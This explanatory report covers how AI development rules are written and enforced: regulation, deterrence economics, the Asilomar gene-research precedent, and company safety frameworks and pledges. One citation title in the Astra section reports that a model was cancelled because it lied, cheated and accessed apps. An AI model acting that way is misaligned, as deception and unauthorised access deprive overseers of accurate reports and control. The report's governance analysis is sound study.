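# Who writes AI development guidelines and who enforces them against developers who ignore them

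## Three questions to ask of any set of AI rules

AI development guidelines are statements of how companies and laboratories should build, test and release artificial intelligence. Most of them concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some guidelines come from the developers, and others come from expert panels, standards organisations, national governments or groups of states. A guideline carries no legal penalty by itself, but if a developer breaches a binding rule, a public authority or a court can punish the breach or order the developer to stop.

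Three questions help explain how any set of AI rules works: who wrote it, who can check whether developers follow it, and what happens to a developer that ignores it. Even excellent rules do little unless someone outside the company can check compliance and someone has the power to act on a breach.

### From training to release

Development begins with training, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, usually to make it better at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. For a frontier model this can take several months. Staff then train the model further, partly so that it declines dangerous requests, and test it. By this time the company may already be using the model for its own work. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by keeping it on its own machines and selling access or by publishing the weights (the numbers that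 training produced). Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and nobody can recall it.

A rule that applies at one stage can miss what happens at another. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why controls on release alone may be inadequate. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies give models to hired testers and use them internally, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release a model and instead sell what it helps them invent. Even a restricted release can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms.

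Rules about training are hard to write because nobody knows beforehand exactly what a model will be able to do. A duty triggered by a model's abilities cannot apply while the developer is still preparing to train it. Lawmakers have therefore used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set one of 10^26. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats such thresholds as only a first filter, because compute roughly indicates ability, which in turn roughly indicates risk.

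### Kinds of rule

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Agencies and ministries then fill in the detail with regulations, though the EU also calls some of its statutes "Regulations", including the AI Act. A technical standard is a specification from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies follow standards by choice, but in the EU, a company that follows one from an officially appointed body is presumed to comply with the law behind it.

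A code of practice describes steps a company can take to show that it meets a statute's general duties, as the EU Code of Practice of July 2025 does for the AI Act. A treaty binds the states that join it, and usually affects a company only through the domestic measures those states then take.

### Who should write them

Developers know more about their own models than anyone else does. Testing for a dangerous ability depends on elicitation, which means drawing the ability out with well-chosen prompts, software tools or extra training. The best technique can differ between models. Schuett and colleagues concluded in 2024 that legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise to specify in detail when a company should hold a model back.

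The same paper gives the case against leaving the matter to developers. A company that expects the winner of a race to take everything may sacrifice safety to get there first. Much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders, and it could exceed anything the company could pay in compensation. There is also a democratic argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, that elected governments ought to have a say in how companies build these systems if the systems will transform society.

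Other rule-writers have a different mix of these advantages. Independent experts have no product to sell, but they depend on companies for access and have no mandate from voters. Standards bodies include many parties, which makes them slow when they need consensus, and industry can come to dominate them. Regulators can often revise a rule sooner than a parliament can, but they tend to lack technical staff. Legislatures have the best claim to legitimacy but usually take the longest to change their rules. An international body could keep developers from escaping rules by moving to a laxer country, if states with rival interests could agree on its powers.

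Any regulator risks capture, which means coming to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Anderljung and colleagues attribute it to a lack of knowledge, since an agency without its own experts has to rely on what companies tell it. Their remedies include bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, rotating staff, and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Their own paper illustrates how hard it is to separate rulemaking from industry, as its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would cover. That does not refute its arguments, and the paper warns that regulation can strengthen established firms against newcomers.

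*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a standard work on how governments police business, argues that the close, repeated contact that lets a regulator and a company cooperate also lets the company win the regulator over. The book proposes "tripartism", which gives citizens' associations a place in the process as a third party. Braithwaite has since made the stronger claim that without some third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

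They also described "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state steps in when the company fails to enforce them. California's SB 53 is similar in that companies write the rules and the state holds companies to them.

### Principles or detailed rules

Whoever writes the rules must decide how specific to make them. They can write a principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, or a detailed rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. For AI, a principle might require that frontier systems be safe and secure, while a detailed rule might require developers to run a particular test, using a particular protocol, before release.

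Schuett and colleagues describe the trade-offs between detailed rules and principles. Detailed rules make it clear what a company must do and make a breach easy to prove. But they go out of date, and they can encourage box-ticking or even gaming, as in the paper's example of Volkswagen cheating on diesel emissions tests. Whoever writes them must also know which behaviour would reduce the danger. American biosafety guidance can specify where laboratories should put handwashing sinks because the hazards are familiar. Principles let the company find the best method and still apply when technology changes, but a regulator must then judge case by case, at greater expense and with more room for arbitrary decisions.

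They recommended starting mostly with principles, putting regulators and outside reviewers close to the developers, building up the regulators' expertise quickly, and moving towards detailed rules as good practice settled. They made exceptions where the content of a rule was already clear, such as the categories of information a developer should report. Regulation can also move the other way. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after finding that the requirements were burdensome and failed to prevent major accidents.

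The argument depends on whether a regulator can recognise bad practice that it could not have specified beforehand. Schuett and colleagues assume that it can, with help from independent experts where necessary. If it cannot, a principle such as "be safe" leaves the company to judge itself, even if the principle is law. Schuett and colleagues concede that companies' poor incentives are a problem for both vague and exact rules, since a firm may interpret a vague duty to suit itself or exploit the loopholes in an exact one.

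### Who can see whether developers comply

In 2023, before the EU had finished its AI Act, Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier regulation needed three things: a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough.

The simplest source of information is the developer's own report, whether voluntary or compulsory. It is cheap, but the company chooses what to test and how to describe the result. An external auditor can correct for this by checking the company's claims, if it has enough access, time and skill. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shallow audit can do harm by creating false assurance. Inspectors with legal powers can demand documents and enter premises, and Schuett and colleagues suggested that some regulators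 might work permanently in developers' offices. Incident reports reveal what has already gone wrong, provided the company noticed and admitted it. Whistleblowers can expose what the company would rather hide. Chip metering, in which the hardware records how much computing it has done, would in principle depend less on anyone's honesty.

These channels reinforce one another, and how inspectors behave affects what they are told. Braithwaite watched coal mine safety directors and nursing home managers take an inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who came as friendly persuaders heard such tips, while tough enforcers heard few. Yet Ayres and Braithwaite thought the tips also depended on a credible threat of punishment, because people inform partly to stay out of trouble themselves.

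### What can happen to a developer that refuses

The mildest response is publicity. Financial regulators in the EU and the United States publish the names of firms they have penalised, and the embarrassment is part of the penalty. An authority may also impose a fine, a court may order a developer to stop a practice, or a government may keep a product off its market. Victims may sue for damages, which lawyers call liability. Prosecutors may bring criminal charges where the law allows. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips can also deny them to a developer.

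Most of these follow a breach, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that it meets the standard before it may proceed, as drug makers and airlines already must. Anderljung and colleagues considered one licence for wide release and, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release, a second for development. The second might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The United States already controls some other activities at the research stage. It requires a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft, and it makes most holders of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins register and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be too burdensome for the systems of 2023.

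Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the enforcement pyramid to guide how an authority chooses among its powers. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Next it can temporarily close the business or suspend its licence, and at the tip it can revoke the licence permanently. The regulator gets tougher with a company that cheats and relents when the company reforms.

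The lower steps make the threat at the top believable. An agency whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know this. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. A company that can negotiate for years without penalty has reason to delay, even if it means to comply eventually.

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this idea as arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds strong evidence that graded responses achieve more than uniform punishment of every violation, though national laws do not always permit them. But a regulator who climbs the pyramid needs time to escalate. If a nursing home ignores a warning, the regulator can still impose a penalty the next month, but no penalty can undo the release of a dangerous AI model once its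 developer has published the weights.

### When breaking a rule pays

Economists offer a simple test of whether a threatened penalty is large enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the chance of punishment and F the size of the fine. If the company keeps the gain even when caught, it ends up with G − F with probability p, and with G otherwise. On average it receives:

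p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F

If the company cares only about the average outcome and would gain nothing extra by complying, breaking the rule is profitable whenever G is greater than the expected penalty, p × F. In an example from Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain loss of $100.

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by skipping the safety tests a law requires and releasing its model three months early. The fine is $1 billion, but the regulator has few staff and no access to test records, so the chance of punishment is 2%. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the developer profits by skipping the tests. At that chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the fine were only $100 million, but auditors checked the records before every release and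 the chance of punishment were 60%, the expected penalty would be $60 million and the developer would do better to run the tests.

Raising F looks cheaper than hiring inspectors, but it has limits. Stigler observed that if minor assault and murder are both punished by death, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. By the same logic, a developer that faces closure for a late report has little reason to avoid doing something worse. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe a change in the chance of conviction affects offending more than a change in the punishment. The simple formula cannot explain this, since doubling either number doubles the product.

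It also leaves out the harm to everyone else, because G measures only the company's gain. A fine that deters most breaches may therefore be inadequate where a single breach would be irreversible. Damage to reputation can raise the penalty well above the fine, especially for a company that sells to cautious customers. F is also limited to what the company can pay. If the invented developer has only $50 million, it can pay only half of the $100 million fine, so the expected penalty at 60% falls to $30 million and skipping the tests becomes profitable again. Since a larger fine would not help, the authority would have to act earlier, for instance by requiring insurance or a licence, or penalise individuals, as American securities regulators do when they bar people from serving as company directors.

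## Gene research: scientists wrote the rules and funders enforced them

AI researchers who want their field to set its own rules often point to the biologists who did this in the 1970s. Those biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and to grow it inside bacteria. They paused some experiments, met in 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and agreed on how to do the work safely. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, then made a stricter version of their rules a condition of its grants.

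### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into E. coli, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later. In 1973, after other researchers had moved antibiotic-resistance genes into E. coli, scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

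Berg's committee published its answer in *Science* in July 1974 as a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory body to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. It conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

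The letter had no force beyond the standing of its eleven signatories, who included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, the leaders of the gene-splicing work that had caused the alarm. Yet Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission, knew of no violations of the pause it called for. But the pause lasted only about seven months, and everyone expected a meeting at the end of it.

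### Who met at Asilomar, and what they agreed

Berg's organising committee invited 150 people to the February 1975 conference, 60 from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists. A few lawyers also came, along with researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric and 16 reporters who had promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The Boston-Cambridge chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative there but sent an open letter arguing that such decisions needed public participation. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) adds that nobody came from China or the Global South.

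The participants at Asilomar did not discuss biological weapons, although members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme that their country had recently begun. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), also by Cobb, points out that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against such weapons, was absent. They hardly discussed money either. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had secretly sought a patent on a key gene-splicing technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

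The participants agreed that most experiments should resume, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of safeguards. The lowest required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not to eat, drink or smoke at the bench. The highest required them to work behind airlocks, shower on leaving and treat all waste and exhaust air. The riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. Some experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. The scientists expected to revise the levels as they learned more. They could only urge colleagues to use the document as a guide until governments produced their own codes.

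### Grants as the means of enforcement

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued full guidelines in June 1976, after sixteen more months of debate, much of it public. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied at once to its own laboratories and those of its approximately 25,000 grantees and contractors.

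Each type of permitted experiment now had a physical and a biological containment level. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains the scheme. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, the precautions used for the deadliest known germs. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory. Of the three biological levels, EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of E. coli. EK2 required a strain so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

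Oversight began at each institution, which set up a biosafety committee to review its researchers' experiments. The national committee advised on the rules and on which bacteria and DNA carriers were safe to use. NIH could withdraw funding from a scientist who broke the rules, a severe threat to a university biologist with no comparable source of money. But rule-breakers were less likely to be caught because the NIH office in charge was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed".

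Because the guidelines were not a statute, NIH could also loosen them quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how it did so as scientists came to think the early fears were exaggerated. By July 1981 NIH had exempted work with the standard strain of E. coli, which researchers used in about 80% of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

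### Two early breaches

The first known breach took place at UCSF, during a race to clone the rat gene for insulin. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that can carry a gene into bacteria). The guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. UCSF heard of the approval by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher newly arrived from Germany, apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. By Cook-Deegan's account, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, but went on to confirm on 2 March that he had cloned the gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had consulted NIH's deputy director, and then repeated the work with a certified plasmid. UCSF announced the result in May without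 mentioning the breach.

The public learned of the breach from a report in Science on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) described scientists wondering how UCSF had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The Senate held hearings, and both UCSF and NIH investigated, but neither took further action. The breach had endangered nobody, because pBR322 turned out to be safer than its replacement. The inquiries were not thorough, and in a 1995 patent case a federal judge relied on facts that they had not brought to light.

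NIH treated a deliberate violation more harshly. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both patients that he would not use it. His own university's ethics committee rejected the plan the day after he finished treating the second patient. When rumours spread among blood researchers, an NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied everything. A newspaper broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department, and NIH ended several of his grants early. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to relevant grant applications. Cook-Deegan judges the punishment "swift and fair", and it probably warned others. But it came after the treatment, and the committee the patients depended on for protection could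 not stop Cline from treating them abroad.

### Laboratories that took no grants

The threat of losing grants did not affect companies that had none. Other federal agencies adopted the NIH guidelines for the research they funded, and most companies chose to comply, but nobody could force them to. Congress considered several ways to extend oversight to companies, including a licensing system. One bill, introduced in 1980, would only have required those not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. None of these bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and by then the research looked less dangerous and more beneficial.

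Some cities acted instead. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stopped all recombinant DNA work that needed the two highest containment levels and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. On the board's advice, the city in 1977 banned research at the highest level, P4, and required all other recombinant DNA research to comply strictly with the NIH guidelines, regardless of who funded it. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that companies at first tried to escape such rules. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, took gene-cloning experiments to a British military laboratory because he feared delay in Cambridge.

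Yet in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory because it wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and preferred known rules to the uncertainty of neighbouring towns. When it turned out that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance, Biogen helped negotiate a new one. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted having to renew its permit every year. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed similar rules.

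The federal government still enforces its rules mainly through its grants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a May 2025 order that suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a germ more harmful or more contagious. In July 2026 a new policy banned federal funding for a defined set of these experiments. A funding ban alone does not stop a laboratory that has other sources of money.

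### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

A stricter norm covered changes to human embryos, because a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In 2015 Baltimore chaired the organising committee of an international summit in Washington, co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee declared in a non-binding statement that it would be irresponsible to use such editing in patients until scientists had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but breaking the rules was not a specific criminal offence.

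He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, ignored both. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018, and He registered the trial only afterwards, in November. On 25 November the journalist Antonio Regalado, who had found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials, revealed the project in MIT Technology Review. The Associated Press, which had already interviewed He, reported the births within hours.

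Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's intentions, and at least one knew of the pregnancy. Some had urged him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public. When he presented his work at a second summit, in Hong Kong, three days after the story broke, Baltimore told the audience that the scientific community's self-regulation had failed.

Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo. The prison sentence was far heavier than any penalty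 NIH could have imposed, but it could not undo the changes to the three children's genes.

### Carrying the model over to AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, copied the model openly. In January 2017 it brought more than 100 AI researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI that improves or copies itself should be under strict controls. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among the thousands who signed. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that created no legal duties.

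The conference copied the setting of the 1975 meeting, but its principles were harder to enforce. The biologists had specified which experiments to defer and what equipment the others needed, so a local committee could check a laboratory against their list. Nobody could inspect a company for "cooperation" in the same way, and no funder was ready to make the AI principles a condition of its money. In March 2023 the institute published something closer to the 1974 letter, a call for all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but none of the leading developers announced a pause in response.

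There are still reasons to take the precedent seriously. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a study that found parallels between gene research and AI, including risks that are new and hard to reason about. In both fields, the people doing the work understood the hazards before officials did. Matching safeguards to levels of danger also suits a technology whose risks are uncertain, and some AI companies have borrowed the idea for their safety frameworks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats Asilomar as evidence that controls need not hold back science, because decades of productive research followed with no documented harm to public health.

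That record is better evidence for the claim about progress than for any claim about safety. The feared hazards turned out to be slight. NIH exempted most of the work within five years, and no disaster followed. In 1982 a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the main result was a political crisis for the company. The work never posed the kind of danger the rules were meant to contain, so we can learn little from their success about how similar rules would work if advanced AI proved as dangerous as some researchers fear.

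The bigger difference is who pays. Only a few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, and only a few companies can train frontier models now, so in both cases the key people could all meet together. But most of the biologists depended on a single public agency for money, while frontier developers rely on investors and sales. A government could refuse to buy from a developer that ignored a guideline, but a company with enough other customers could afford to lose the contract. There is also more to gain from a breach now. Ullrich's group was competing for scientific credit and perhaps a patent, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose its market to a rival.

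*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), a reassessment at the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, argues that the meeting's legacy lies more in its approach to self-regulation than in its specific rules, and calls Asilomar's reputation "near-mythic". In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. This time the organisers also invited social scientists, activists and Indigenous people. The participants could not agree on a single position, so they issued 27 separate appeals, each needing support from only a tenth of those present. The most detailed appeal concerned AI in biotechnology.

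Cobb, who attended, concludes that the scientists of 1975 accepted rules largely because they feared harsher ones from the government. He also thinks that a technology should be debated before it becomes a business, and that it is too late to do this for AI. Scheffler's history of Cambridge gives some reason to doubt that it is ever too late. Biogen was a commercial venture from the start, but it accepted binding local rules because it needed a building permit in a particular city. A government has the same leverage over an AI developer only if the developer needs something it can't easily get elsewhere.

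## Company safety policies: developers write the rules and judge themselves

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do at each level of danger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to develop the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with such policies in late 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A developer that writes its own framework answers mainly to itself, unlike the biologists of the 1970s, who answered to the agency that funded them. However, California's SB 53 now lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework.

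### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

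OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cyberattacks if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general aim. Under its rules, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

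OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with slower investigations, such as having experts try to draw out the dangerous ability. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best software tools available. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

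The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group also reads a report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's top management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees management's decisions.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and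 receives scores. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and required its strictest security for all work on Astra. Some Astra training met that standard and continued, while many other jobs stayed paused.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The model went on sale that month as GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

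So crossing the threshold changed what OpenAI did and somewhat hindered its research. But OpenAI had also defined "Critical", run the tests, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out this weakness when the framework was released. The framework's sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so in the reviewer's view it "isn't much of a commitment".

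At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to approve a Risk Report every three to six months. The company then publishes the report with some passages removed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

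Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can ask for a review at other times. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who need the Trust's approval and may not have a financial interest in the company. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly. The most useful protection may be internal. At least 200 employees see the full report and staff can report breaches anonymously, so the company would find it hard to hide a false statement from them.

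Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 update but calls its new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still depends on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The companies had made broader promises first, in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society and apply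 AI to problems such as disease. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

These commitments had no deadline or penalty. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. The first round covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory could sell its existing models as before.

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state the point at which the risk from a model became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Four more companies signed later.

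Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published one in August 2025. Six of the original sixteen companies were still missing from METR's list late that year: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Seoul agreement gave nobody the power to penalise them.

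### Grading companies on what they publish

Since no authority checks these promises, outside researchers have tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

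The scores are better evidence of how openly companies account for their promises than of whether they keep them. A company that scored zero here may have protected its weights but published nothing about it, either to avoid helping thieves or because it didn't bother. A company could also score well by describing protections that do not work.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. In its July edition, a panel of outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute also surveyed the companies, so the evidence went somewhat beyond public documents. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company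 Mistral failed.

The companies did best on sharing information, where the top grade was B+. The top grade for their safety frameworks was B-. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which concerns their preparations for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people. None scored above D+ in that category, and six of the nine failed.

The grades depend on the panel's opinions and on what the institute chooses to measure. The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause. Still, anyone can check several of the facts behind the grades, such as whether a company has a framework, whether it has changed a promise, and whether it released a model with a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Public documents rarely show how hard the testers tried, whether a thief could steal the model's weights, or what managers did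 when staff objected. They may not mention a model if the company uses it only internally. To learn these things, an outsider needs access that the company can refuse.

### Rewriting the rules

Outsiders can at least compare successive versions of a policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

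OpenAI revised its own safety framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The new version allowed it to release a model rated High if there were adequate safeguards. OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, from the framework and left it to its terms of service and its monitoring of users.

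The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements for a particular danger if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

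These are real limits, but OpenAI applies them itself, and the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as the danger spreads. Once criminals can get help with cyberattacks from a careless company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to its rival's. If every developer adopted it, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

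Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. For more than two years, the core of the policy stayed the same while the details changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described that core as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. According to its page of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May, the month it first put one of its security standards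 into effect, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

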